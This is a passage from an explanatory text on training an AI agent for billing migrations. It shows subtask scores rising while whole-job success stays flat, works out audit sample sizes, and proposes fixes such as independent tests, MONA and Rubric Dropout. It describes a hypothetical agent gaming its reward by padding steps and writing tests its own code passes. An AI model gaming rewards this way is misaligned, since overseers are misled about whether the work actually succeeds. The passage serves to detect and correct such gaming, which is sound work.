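4. Among these 20, subtract the share of migrations that work as a whole from the share in which all six subtasks passed, and follow this gap from month to month.

The results might look like this:

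| Month | All six subtasks passed | Worked as a whole | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 5 points |
| April | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 20 points |
| July | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 35 points |

The part scores improved steadily without any matching improvement in the migrations. With 20 audits, one job moves the gap by 5 points, so the January figure could easily be luck. The July figure has a standard error of about 11 points, so it is almost certainly not luck. The firm would need about 140 audits, or seven months' worth, to measure a gap of 10 points to within 5 points either way.

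The audits can also reveal a fault that nobody has thought of, but 20 may not be enough. If a fault affects 5% of the jobs, 10 of the 200 migrations have it. The chance that n random checks miss all ten is

(190/200) × (189/199) × … × ((191 − n)/(201 − n)).

This falls below 5% at n = 51, so the firm must check 51 of the 200 jobs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. (If each job independently has a 5% chance of the fault, so that the number of faulty jobs can vary, the answer is 59.) The same calculation for rarer and commoner faults gives:

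| Jobs with the fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 20 checks find it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 13 | 99% |
| 10 of 200 | 51 | 66% |
| 2 of 200 | 155 | 19% |

If the fault persists at 5%, 20 audits a month for three months have about a 96% chance of finding it. That may be soon enough for a wrongly formatted invoice, but not for a fault that exposes card details. For a serious fault, the firm would do better to write a specific check and run it on every job.

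These figures assume that a full check always finds the fault. The results also come late, because comparing a month of bills takes a month. In the meantime, the firm can watch for the quicker signs, such as a change in the number of steps.

### When part scores rise and the jobs do not improve

By July, the firm should stop training on the current scores, because more training would probably widen the gap. It can go back to a version of the agent from before the gap opened. Then it should look at the seven audited migrations that passed all six subtasks but failed as a whole, since the right change depends on why they failed.

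The firm could start by having a stronger judge, or an engineer, regrade the subtasks in those seven. If many of the passes were wrong, the firm needs a better judge or clearer criteria. If the passes were right, the list is missing a requirement, such as sending an invoice through both the script and the payment code. The firm can add that requirement or score those two subtasks as one chunk. It can also base more of the reward on a score for the whole job, provided it keeps a separate set of audits that the agent isn't trained on.

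If the agent has been padding its work, the firm can count repeated steps only once, or replace the separate step rewards with a single verdict. If the payment code passes the agent's own tests but fails the firm's, the firm can score the code on tests the agent didn't write. If the firm has no independent tests, it can stop the later score from counting toward the reward for the test-writing step, as in MONA.

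Two other methods make a list of criteria harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. It also describes an existing method, Rubric Dropout, which removes randomly chosen criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. Neither method measures whether the firm's migrations work, so the firm should keep auditing after any of these changes.
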